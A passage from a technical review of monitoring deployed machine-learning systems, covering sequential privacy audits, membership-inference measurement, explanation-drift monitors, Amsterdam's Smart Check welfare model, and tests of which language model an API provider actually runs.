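If the claim is ε = 1 with a negligible δ, the limit τ is about 0.65. If f(X) − f(Y) is 1.0 for every pair, each pair exceeds the limit by 0.35. The largest stake allowed in theory is 1/(2 + τ), or about 0.38, so wealth grows by 13% per pair and passes 20 at the 25th pair. In the practical version, the stake is at most half as large, which would take 48 pairs, plus more to learn f and λ. The alarm shows that ε is not 1, but a difference of 1.0 is consistent with any ε above about 1.8. To estimate how large ε must be, the auditor tests several values in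 parallel and reports the smallest one not rejected.

González and colleagues tested this on small programs that release an average with added noise. The faulty versions used the exact number of records in the calculation, which can reveal whether a person is included. With a claimed ε of 0.01, the audit caught three of the four faulty versions in all 20 runs, after 192 to 331 pairs on average. It caught the fourth in 17 of 20 runs, after about 1,140 pairs. It never rejected a correct version. The paper reports that the number of samples needed fell from 50,000 to a few hundred. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had missed two of the faults even with 500,000 samples. At ε = 0.1, the audit caught the fourth fault in only one of 20 runs, so the improvement depends heavily on the fault and the claimed ε.

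They also audited DP-SGD, the usual way of training neural networks with differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change each training step and adds noise. The auditor could see inside the training process and compared steps with and without an artificial record (a canary). For an implementation that was not private, the audit rejected a claimed ε of 0.01 after 60 observations on average and 0.1 after 75, well before a single training run was complete. A correct implementation passed in all five runs. These values of ε apply to one training step, not to the finished model.

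The method is weak when the claimed ε is large, because the maximum mean discrepancy can't exceed √2 (about 1.414) however much a procedure leaks, and τ approaches √2 as ε grows. At the bank's yearly total of ε = 6, τ is 1.407, which leaves a gap of only about 0.007 in which to detect a violation. In the non-private implementation, the estimated lower limit on ε was only 0.59 after 2,500 observations. González and colleagues report difficulties from about ε = 0.6 upwards.

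### Testing the whole trade-off curve

*Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing an attacker's errors directly. Let F again be the chance of naming an outsider as a member and N the chance of missing a real member. f-differential privacy requires every possible attack to satisfy N ≥ f(F), where the curve f gives the lowest N allowed for each F. The usual definition with ε and δ corresponds to a curve made of straight line segments.

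The auditor trains a classifier to tell X from Y and keeps estimating its two error rates. If the claim is ε = 1 with δ = 0, and the classifier wrongly names 5% of outsiders but misses only 70% of members instead of the required 86%, its point lies below the curve. The audit rejects the claim once the point is further below than chance would explain, with a margin of error designed for repeated looking. On two of the faulty programs, it needed far fewer pairs than the betting audit:

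| Type of noise and claimed ε | Pairs needed, González and colleagues | Pairs needed, Kutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 0.01 | 264 | 61 |
| Gaussian, 0.1 | 562 | 72 |
| Laplace, 0.01 | 331 | 81 |
| Laplace, 0.1 | 920 | 115 |

Kutta and colleagues expect the older betting audit to have advantages for some outputs with many dimensions. Its 5% error limit also holds exactly, whereas theirs is an approximation that improves with the size of the initial sample. But for these two programs, the discrepancy falls below τ once the claimed ε exceeds about 0.43 (Gaussian) or 0.34 (Laplace), and the betting audit then can't reliably find the fault, however much data it has.

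Another test used a realistic image model with 10,000 canaries in a single training run. The calculated privacy limit was ε = 6.56, and the audit never rejected this value in 250 repetitions. It rejected a false claim of 5.41 in about 35% of the repetitions and a false claim of 4.88 in more than 99%, on average with fewer than 3,000 canaries. So a sequential audit can work for the larger values of ε that such models often have. But the repetitions reused scores from one training run, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again.

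### Using the audits on a live service

Both audits need runs on two neighbouring datasets that the auditor has chosen. A bank's live loan service has one model, trained on one set of borrowers, and no second model trained with one of them left out. The bank therefore has no pair to test, however long it records applications.

The bank can instead audit its training program each month before the new model goes into service. If the auditor sees only finished models, each output requires a complete training run, so even 61 pairs of outputs require 122 runs. That is practical for a small scoring model but not for a large language model. With access to the individual training steps, the auditor can run the test during retraining and stop the process if the noise is missing. Either way, a clean result applies only to the chosen pair of datasets, and another person's record might be less well protected.

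Auditing with canaries takes fewer resources but has drawbacks. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues point out in *Detectability without Interference* (2026) that standard audits insert a canary in well over 100 training runs, while single-run audits insert many canaries, which can interfere with one another and weaken the test. A bank may also hesitate to add thousands of invented borrowers to the training data of a model that decides real cases.

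Some newer methods audit a model that is already trained. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses identifiers already in the training data as canaries. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, compare known members with known non-members. The two groups often differ in other ways. For example, if the members applied in 2024 and the non-members in 2026, an attack might detect the year rather than the membership. Cebere and colleagues correct for such differences with methods from causal inference. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) notes that any audit of this kind needs assumptions about how the data are distributed, so its results are more conditional than those of an audit in which a coin toss decides who is a member.

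### Membership inference as a measurement

Instead of making a formal privacy claim, organisations often attack their own model to see how many members of its training set they can identify. They usually measure the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, for example the share of members identified when only one non-member in 1,000 is wrongly labelled a member.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack because it hides the people at greatest risk. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 outsiders identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Its accuracy is 50.25%, barely better than guessing, yet ten people have lost their privacy completely. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) recommends measuring an attack's success at low false-positive rates. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses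 are Misleading* (2024) shows that a developer can make an average look arbitrarily good by adding "safe" records, and it constructs a blatantly non-private defence that passes existing tests.

The strongest common attack, the likelihood ratio attack, compares the model's loss (how wrong its prediction is) on a record with the losses of reference models trained with and without that record. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* that the attack requires tens to hundreds of reference models, each taking as much computation to train as the original. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* that the amount of computation leads people to report averages over many records instead of the risk for each one.

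For models that are often retrained, Dodd and colleagues estimate the strong attack's true-positive rate with less computation. They compare the model's losses on its training data with those on held-out test data. Unusual records normally have high losses, but training can lower them, so the training data lack the test data's long tail of high losses. The strong attack tends to identify the people whose records are missing from that tail. In image classifiers, the size of this effect predicted the attack's true-positive rate with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. In language models, where the tail is less pronounced, a different summary of the same losses was off by 1.8 points.

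A bank has both sets of losses after every retraining, so it could calculate the estimate each month with almost no extra computation. It would first have to check the estimate against the full attack on its own kind of data, because the evidence comes from images and text.

### PrivacyGuard and PANORAMIA

*PrivacyGuard* is an open-source tool from Meta, described by Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*. It runs several attacks and converts their success into a value of ε. With TPR as the true-positive rate and FPR as the false-positive rate, the limit that differential privacy sets on an attacker's errors can be rearranged to

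$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

An attack that correctly identifies 1% of members while wrongly identifying 0.1% of non-members as members therefore implies an ε of at least 2.3, if δ is negligible and the rates are exact. In practice the rates are estimates. The tool's headline figure is the highest upper end of the 95% intervals across hundreds of attack settings, so it tends to be too high. It is useful as a warning, but an auditor who wants to prove a violation should use the lower end of an interval and correct for the number of settings tried.

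The tool also tests whether language models reproduce training text. Given the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of an email from the company Enron, a model with 12 billion parameters produced the next 50 in about 5% of cases when it always chose the most likely continuation. If a model instead samples at random and reproduces a text with probability p in one attempt, it does so at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. A text with p = 1% therefore has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 attempts.

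*PANORAMIA*, by Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues (2024), is meant for someone who knows only part of the training data, such as a hospital that contributed records to a shared model. It doesn't require retraining the model or having real records from outside the training data. A generator trained on some of the known records produces artificial ones. One classifier, the attack, then tries to tell real records from artificial ones using each record and the model's loss on it. A second classifier, the baseline, uses only the record. If the attack does better than the baseline, the difference should come from what the model leaks.

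For one overtrained image model, the attack scored 3.60 and the baseline 2.44, a leakage of 1.16 on the scale of ε. An audit that controlled the training data measured 1.41 on the same model. For a language model, the method measured 2.40 and the audit 5.73. Kazmi and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is not a true lower limit on ε, because the method counts as leakage any difference between real and artificial records that the attack finds and the baseline misses. On tabular data, the kind that a loan model uses, the results varied too much to be conclusive.

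### Why a failed attack does not prove privacy

A successful attack shows that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but a model that withstands one attack may still leak to an attacker with better methods or more resources. In Melis and colleagues' image experiment, the full likelihood ratio attack gave an ε of 2.37. A version that needs less computation, because it uses only reference models trained without the record, gave 1.11 on the same model. Someone who had run only that version would have reported less than half the leakage. A third attack, on a similarly trained model, gave an interval from −0.75 to 1.76, which includes zero and so is consistent with no leakage.

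An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) proves that in some simple settings, every successful attack needs many more samples from the population than the model was trained on. An auditor with few test records may therefore fail where a data broker with millions would succeed. Attacks also tend to improve, and a model released today can still be attacked with next year's methods.

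For models trained with differential privacy at a guaranteed ε of 15, 10 and 2, PANORAMIA measured only 1.13, 0.26 and 0. The guarantee may be much too cautious for ordinary records, or the attack may be missing something, and the figures don't show which. Only a proof about the training procedure gives an upper limit on privacy loss, and it holds only if the code implements the procedure correctly. It therefore makes sense to use both a filter to keep the total loss within the budget and attacks to look for mistakes.

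### Watching for suspicious queries

Other monitors watch the customers instead of the model. Most are meant to detect model extraction, in which someone sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes systems that look for unusual patterns in successive queries, unusual user behaviour, or too much information revealed in the model's answers. Pattern monitors work well against large numbers of structured queries but less well against attackers who imitate normal customers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) calls such monitoring "a filter, not a wall", and warns that a customer who tests a model from ten accounts can look just like an attacker.

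Membership inference is harder to detect, because a single query about one person has no pattern. Limiting the number of queries per customer doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of extracting the text, allowing ten attempts instead of 100 reduces the overall chance from 63% to about 10%, unless the attacker opens more accounts.

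## Experiments on explanations as a thing to monitor and as a warning signal

A bank may tell a refused loan applicant that their debt was too high. It then has reason to check whether debt drove the decision and whether similar applicants get similar explanations. The bank can also use feature attributions internally as a warning signal. If debt suddenly counts for much more than it did in January, something may have gone wrong with the model or its data.

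People often confuse monitoring explanations with using them as a warning signal because both involve tracking attributions over time. But customers may want stable explanations, while a warning signal is useless if it doesn't change when the model goes wrong. The literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists attribution drift among monitored properties. Checks on the explanations themselves are less common. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, observes that organisations rarely monitor whether explanations stay faithful to the model as carefully as they monitor accuracy.

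### Comparing the order of features

Amazon's Model Monitor, an early commercial service for models that run in the company's cloud, checks whether features keep their order of importance. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, give the formula. Let a(f) be the importance of feature f in the training data, f₁, f₂, … the order of the features there, and f′₁, f′₂, … their order in recent data. The score, called normalized discounted cumulative gain, is

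$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

The logarithm gives first place full weight, second place 63% and third place 50%. The score is 1 if the order has not changed, and the service raises an alert when the score drops below 0.9.

Suppose that in the bank's training data, income moves an applicant's score by 10 points on average, debt by 6 and years in the job by 4. The bottom of the fraction is 10 + 6/1.585 + 4/2, or 15.8. If years in the job moves above debt in the ranking, the top is 15.5 and the result is 0.98. If debt moves above income instead, the result is 0.91. Neither change causes an alert. If years in the job moves from last place to first, the result is 0.84 and the alert goes off.

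The most important feature in the bank's decisions could change without an alert. The formula also uses only the old importance values, so if income's average effect doubled to 20 points and the order stayed the same, the result would still be exactly 1. Nigenda and colleagues present attribution drift as an early, label-free sign of falling accuracy, but their main experiments concern retraining, bias alarms and the load from data collection.

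### Telling old attributions from new ones

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, compare the attributions themselves. Their detector works in four steps.

1. Calculate attributions for cases that come from the same population as the training data but that the model did not train on. Label them "old".
2. Calculate attributions for recent cases and label them "new".
3. Train a simple classifier on half of these attributions to tell old from new.
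4. Test it on the other half and calculate the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random new case a higher "new" score than a random old one.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier does no better than guessing, so it has found no shift. How much the AUC varies by chance depends on the sample size. With 100 old and 100 new cases in the test half, chance alone can produce an AUC from about 0.42 to 0.58, and with 1,000 of each, from about 0.47 to 0.53. If the AUC is clearly above this range, the classifier's weights show which features' attributions have changed.

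This approach ignores changes that don't matter to the model. If the bank collects phone numbers but the model doesn't use them, a new phone number format would set off an input monitor, but the attribution for that field would stay at zero. The approach can also find changes that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose new applicants earn 20,000 less than before and owe 10,000 less. In the bank's formula, they lose ten points for income and gain ten for debt, so their scores stay the same but the attributions change. Attributions add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so the predictions can't shift unless the attributions do.

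*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compared the detector with other monitors under two kinds of gradually increasing shift. In artificial data, two features became correlated while each feature's own distribution stayed the same. In US income data, a growing share of people came from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data. The table shows the correlation between each monitor's reading and the size of the shift (1 is best).

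| What the monitor compares | Correlated features | New group, logistic regression model | New group, boosted-tree model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Order of features (NDCG) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Inputs, one feature at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inputs, with a classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by statistical distance | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
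| Predictions, with a classifier | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |

The detector clearly beat both input monitors on the correlated features, but the plain input test matched it on the new group. The classifier on inputs may have done poorly partly because of the type of classifier used. The detector used logistic regression, which can't detect a correlation between two inputs. The monitored model multiplied those inputs, so the correlation changed the average attributions, which logistic regression can detect. If the input monitor also used logistic regression, a more flexible classifier might have done much better.

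The statistical distance between old and new predictions performed nearly as well as the detector in all three columns, and it requires no attributions. The detector is therefore preferable mainly because it also identifies the features involved. When Mougan Navarro applied a model trained on Californian census data from 2014 to data from 2018, the attributions changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where place of birth was the main cause. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for supply-chain forecasts, uses attributions to find the cause of a drift and choose a remedy.

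A high correlation in the table doesn't show that the model got worse, and it doesn't measure false alarms. The AUC is also hard to compare between models, because for the same shift it ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 depending on the model and the type of classifier.

Mougan Navarro acknowledges the more basic problem that the detector cannot detect real drift that occurs on its own. Such drift changes neither the inputs nor the model, so the attributions stay the same. The detector would probably react to the bank's situation in June, because the model's approval rate for group B fell, but counting approvals by group would show the same fall and which group it affected.

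Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, object that it is unclear when a change in attributions signals a real loss of performance, and that attributions calculated on drifted data may themselves be unreliable. They instead match recent cases with similar older ones, restore the old values for different subsets of features, and estimate how much each feature's shift contributed to the model's error. If a data supplier switched from yearly to monthly income, restoring the old incomes should remove most of the estimated loss. But estimating errors without labels also requires assumptions, for example that the model's confidence scores are still accurate on the new data.

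### Stable attributions and rising error rates

Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, report cases in which attributions gave no useful warning. They trained random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees, on the COMPAS and German credit datasets, crime data from US communities, a US survey of household spending and an artificial dataset. They then added drift to the test data, using either Gaussian noise or a much harsher change that multiplied each feature by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and shifted it up or down.

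They calculated attributions with TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for tree models, and compared the most important features before and after adding noise. With Gaussian noise on COMPAS, the top ten features and their order stayed the same for both models. The harsher noise usually changed the order, and often the features too.

For the random forest on COMPAS, they also calculated how often the model wrongly rated people high-risk when drift affected age and race. All figures are percentages.

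| Drift | Group | False-positive rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Protected | 37.8 | 44.5 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Low | Privileged | 10.2 | 13.2 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| High | Protected | 37.8 | 70.4 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| High | Privileged | 10.2 | 36.2 | 68.0 | 63.6 |

Under high drift, the gap between the groups grew from 27.7 to 34.2 points. Age was not among TreeSHAP's top five features before or after the drift, and Zafar and colleagues warn that an auditor who relied on stable attributions would approve the model. The warning is fair, but a gap of almost 28 points should have stopped the approval before any drift. The privileged group's rate also rose more in relative terms, to more than three times its original level.

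However, the attributions must have changed if many more people received a high-risk rating, because attributions add up to the predictions. The ranking of features by average attribution size stayed stable, but that is only a summary of the attributions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against monitors that compare rankings, such as Amazon's, but it didn't test a detector that compares the full attributions.

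A simpler monitor that counts high-risk ratings by group would probably have caught the problem, and it needs no labels. Accuracy fell by only about four points under high drift, so the model must also have identified many more of the people who did reoffend, which means it rated far more people high-risk in both groups.

Artificial noise lets researchers control the strength of a drift and know exactly when it starts, but it resembles a faulty data feed more than a changing population. Zafar and colleagues call it covariate drift, but they scrambled the inputs and kept the outcomes, which changes the relation between the two and so causes real drift as well. Their only test of natural drift took models trained on household spending from 2017 to 2019 and applied them to data from 2020, during the pandemic. The random forest's AUC fell by 1.4 points, and its top five features kept their order.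 The boosted trees' AUC fell by 2.7 points, and only two of their top five features kept their places. The attributions changed more in the model whose AUC fell more, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

Zafar and colleagues propose adding a global surrogate model, a single decision tree that imitates the complex model's predictions. They fit one tree before the drift and another after it, then compare the features that each relies on. This comparison was more sensitive than TreeSHAP. With Gaussian noise on the spending data, the two trees shared only two of their top five features, while TreeSHAP's top five stayed identical. But the random forest's AUC barely moved, from 87.00 to 86.99, so there was little to warn about. On COMPAS, age dropped out of the surrogate's top five after the drift, which reveals a change but doesn't show who was harmed by it.

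The complete system raises an alarm if any of its four checks fails, and it raised one in all 22 combinations of data, drift and model. All of them contained drift, so a system that always raised an alarm would have scored just as well. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to test for false alarms. An obvious test would be to fit two surrogate trees to different samples of unchanged data and see how often their top features differ.

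### When attributions change before the errors do

In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) examine when explanations can give a warning before the damage occurs, using models that classify networks, such as groups of linked payments. Suppose a model can recognise fraud from either of two patterns, and the first slowly disappears. The predictions remain correct because the second pattern is still there, but the attributions move to it at once. The warning period lasts until the second pattern also fails.

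They tested this on artificial networks with 30 runs per type of drift. Harm began when the model's prediction sets fell short of their target of containing the correct answer 90% of the time. Under four kinds of gradual change, the attributions gave a median warning of 8 to 14.5 steps, where a step is a batch of 64 networks. For one of the four, the warning worked only after they added an unplanned second measure. When both patterns vanished suddenly, there was no warning. Warning also depended on whether the model could manage well without the first pattern. When that pattern's nodes disappeared, the 18 models that could do so gave a median warning of 29 steps, and the other 12 gave none.

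The main measure missed a change in background connections that broke the 90% guarantee in all 30 runs. On real Bitcoin transactions with artificial drift, it gave a median of 27 steps' warning, with no false alarms in 15 control runs. But none of the label-free measures tested on the real shutdown of a darknet market gave a warning. The bank's June problem also began with a sudden event, so attributions would be a poor choice as the bank's only alarm.

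### Checking the explanations themselves

An explanation is faithful if the features it names affect the model's output. The bank can test this without labels by changing those features. In the earlier example, an applicant who earns 60,000 scores 64, and the explanation attributes +10 points to income. If the bank replaces the income with the average of 40,000, the score should fall to 54. Replacing five years in the job with the average of four should change the score by only two points.

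Ozechi used this kind of test on card-fraud records with 376 features. The model was an isolation forest, which flags transactions that are easy to separate from the rest. For each explanation, Ozechi replaced the five most important features with their median values from the training data and measured how much the model's output changed. Replacing random features, as a control, changed the output far less, so the explanations identified features that mattered.

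Over four successive periods, the average change in the output fell from 3.5% to 3.2%, a relative drop of 9.1%, while the ranking of the features stayed largely stable. Ozechi concludes that explanations lose fidelity under drift and should be monitored separately. But the drop may reflect the model spreading its reliance over more features, in which case replacing the top five should have less effect even if the explanations are as accurate as ever. The top five features' share of total importance in the explanations did fall slightly, from 18% to 17%. The model's fraud detection also got worse over the same period, so monitoring accuracy would have revealed a problem too.

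The result for updated models is more useful in practice. When Ozechi retrained the model, the features identified in the old model's explanations had about a quarter less effect on the new model's output than those identified in fresh explanations. This difference did not grow over time. If the bank retrains or replaces its model in June, it should generate new explanations from the new model, even for applicants whose details have not changed.

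Stability is easy to measure but harder to interpret. *TriGuard* (2025), a set of tests for image models, calculates attributions for the same image relative to a black image and relative to a blurred one, then computes the distance between the two results. At the bank, the applicant's attributions relative to the average applicant are +10 for income, −8 for debt and +2 for the job. Relative to someone with no income, debt or job, they are +30, −18 and +10. The distance is √(20² + 10² + 8²), or about 24 points. Both explanations are exactly right, and they differ only because they use different reference points. A bank that wants consistent letters has to use the same reference point every time.

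If a language model writes the reasons, the bank can test them by changing the facts. For example, if the stated reason is the applicant's debt, the bank can submit the same application with a lower debt. If the model still refuses, debt alone did not decide the case. If it approves, debt did matter, but the explanation may still leave out another factor, such as the applicant's postcode.

### The computing time of explanations

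An exact Shapley value requires the model's average prediction for every combination of known and unknown features, which means eight combinations for three features and more than a million for 20. TreeSHAP avoids most of this work by using the structure of the model's decision trees. LIME, another common method, fits a small model around each case it explains.

Mougan Navarro timed both methods for a boosted-tree model on a server with four virtual processors. LIME took far longer, and the difference grew with the number of cases and features. Its explanations also vary with the random samples it draws, so Zafar and colleagues left it out of their experiments. Explaining only some of the features saves time, but the monitor then misses shifts in the others.

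A monitor can explain a sample of decisions later instead of explaining every decision while the customer waits. Amazon's service, for example, analyses its records in hourly batches. Szandala and Raczkowski train a separate explainer once and reuse it for all later cases. Once an explanation exists, the fidelity test takes only two more predictions, one with the features named in the explanation replaced and one with random features replaced as a control.

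### Why explanations have no agreed pass mark

Explanations have no fixed reference point like zero in measures of fairness and privacy. People can agree that an approval gap of zero means equal approval rates, even if they disagree about how large a gap a bank should tolerate. With differential privacy, ε = 0 and δ = 0 mean that the outputs reveal nothing about whether any one person took part. In Ozechi's fraud model, by contrast, an explanation letter that named the five most important features would leave out more than four fifths of the total importance. A complete list of 376 contributions would be more faithful, but hardly anyone could use it.

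The available scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the quality of an explanation. For the same explanations in Ozechi's test, the most important feature had 23.8 times the effect of a random one, but the top 20 features had only 12.2 times the effect of 20 random ones. Amazon's alert limit of 0.9 is a default, and Zafar and colleagues leave their limits to the user. A high stability score isn't necessarily good, since explanations should change when the model's reasons for its decisions change.

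A bank can still set a rule for its own model. For instance, it could require that the five features named in its letters have at least ten times the effect of five random ones, always measured with the same method and replacement values. An auditor could check that rule every month. But a factor of ten for this model would be of little use in judging whether another bank's explanations, with different features and a different method, were better or worse.

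## What has been observed in systems in service

Observing systems in service avoids the limits of simulations and replays, but nobody controls what changes in them, and outsiders rarely see the data.

The published cases are also a skewed sample. Reporters have little reason to write about a welfare office whose model works well, and an office that never checks its model won't have found any failures to report. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has investigated welfare-fraud models in five European countries, learned from Rotterdam that the city had never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups more often. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Apart from the moderation records that FairMon processed, the evidence on fairness comes mainly from single cases, which show what can go wrong but not how often. Researchers can more easily study whether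 providers still run the same model, because they can test dozens of services in the same way and also count those that pass.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening of welfare applications from caseworkers. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an article by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw.

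The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. The choice mattered, as the figures that Lighthouse Reports published for the first version of the model show:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
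| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and better on the last.

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. By contrast, caseworkers making their own selections wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

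To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a faulty application. The two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also promised to monitor the model closely during the pilot.

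The pilot ran in mid-2023 (April to July according to the register, June to August according to Lighthouse) and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

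The fairness of Davis and colleagues' surgical models changed over a decade, whereas in Amsterdam the pilot came only about 15 months after the last test application.

### Possible causes of the reversal

One fairly clear cause of the extra investigations is that the training data didn't match the real population. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the cutoff of 0.56 was probably too low for the real population, and that raising it would have solved the problem of extra investigations but not the bias.

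The same difference between populations also affects the city's fairness measure. If π is the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, and FPR is the share of the rest whom the model flags, then

$$\text{share wrongly flagged} = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

In the table, π is about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If π fell to 10% in both groups and the model treated correct applications as before, the share wrongly flagged would rise from 13.7% to 23.3% for Dutch applicants and from 17.7% to 39.5% for non-Dutch applicants. The gap would grow from 4 to 16 percentage points.

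But this doesn't explain the reversal. To equalise the measure on data like those in the table, a model has to flag correct applications from non-Dutch people about 1.3 times as often as correct ones from Dutch people. If π then became the same in both groups, non-Dutch applicants would have more wrong flags, but in the pilot Dutch applicants had more.

The investigators may partly explain why the pattern of wrong flags in the pilot matched that of the caseworkers. In both cases, city staff decided afterwards whether a flag had been wrong, and the city admitted that such labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, these groups would have more "wrong" flags whether the model or the caseworkers did the flagging. The published totals aren't enough to distinguish this effect from a fault in the model.

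Chance may also have contributed to the 22% figure, which Lighthouse gives without a margin of error. If, for example, the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 6.6 points, which includes zero. If the shares were 30% and 36.6% instead, the interval would run from about 2 to 11 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

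### What monitoring could have caught in Amsterdam

Counting flags would have given the quickest warning. About 200 applications would have been enough to show a doubling in the share flagged, from 7% to 14%. At the pilot's pace this would have taken less than two weeks, and no investigation would have had to finish first.

The gap between women and men would have taken much longer to detect. With rates of 14% and 17.1%, the betting test described earlier needs about 2,000 pairs, or 4,000 applications, even with the best possible stake. Collecting that many would have taken seven to eight months at the pilot's pace, plus the time for the investigations. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, which was a realistic estimate. But during those months, real applicants would have faced investigations prompted by a model that the city had reason to distrust.

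A monitor also detects only the gaps it is set up to measure. Lighthouse found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and that reweighting had widened this gap. A spokesperson for the city said its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

When π differs between groups, an imperfect model can't satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once, but a bad model can still improve on several of them together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in adding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. There was a trade-off in Amsterdam, where the gap in the table's last measure grew substantially after reweighting, so it would have made sense to monitor that measure as well.

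Explanations would have been little help. The city had chosen an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scores can be broken down into contributions from each feature, so a caseworker could see that assets or previous benefits had raised a score. But because gender was not a feature, no explanation of a single score could show that women received more wrong flags.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual cases, so Lighthouse sent code for the city to run, and the city returned totals. But the city could no longer reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its new results for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report, although the conclusions stayed the same. If the city had stored a copy of each dataset and model version, it could have avoided both problems.

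### Testing which model a service is running

Amsterdam knew which model it was using, but a bank that rents a language model over the internet, for example to write its refusal letters, has to rely on what the provider tells it. To save money, the provider might store the model's weights with fewer digits (quantization), or it might retrain the model or substitute another. The bank's earlier tests would then have been run on a different model from the one now writing its letters.

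Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider's service, and collects several answers from each. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers. The test therefore checks whether answers from different sources differ more than answers from the same source.

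To compare two answers, it counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. Let P be the trusted copy and Q the service, and let k̄ be the average number of matches. The test statistic, an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy that also appeared in the privacy audits, is

$$\bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose the trusted copy answers "the bank opened" and "the bank closed", and the service answers "a shop opened" and "a shop closed". Compared word by word, the two answers from each source match in two places, while answers from different sources match in 0.5 places on average. The result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The auditor then checks whether chance could explain this by shuffling the four answers into new pairs and recalculating. The two other ways of pairing them give 0 and −3, so the real grouping has the highest value. However, this would happen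 by chance one time in three even if the sources did not differ, so four answers are too few to show a difference.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models (those that put hidden statistical marks in their text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It nearly always detected a completely different model but often missed a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

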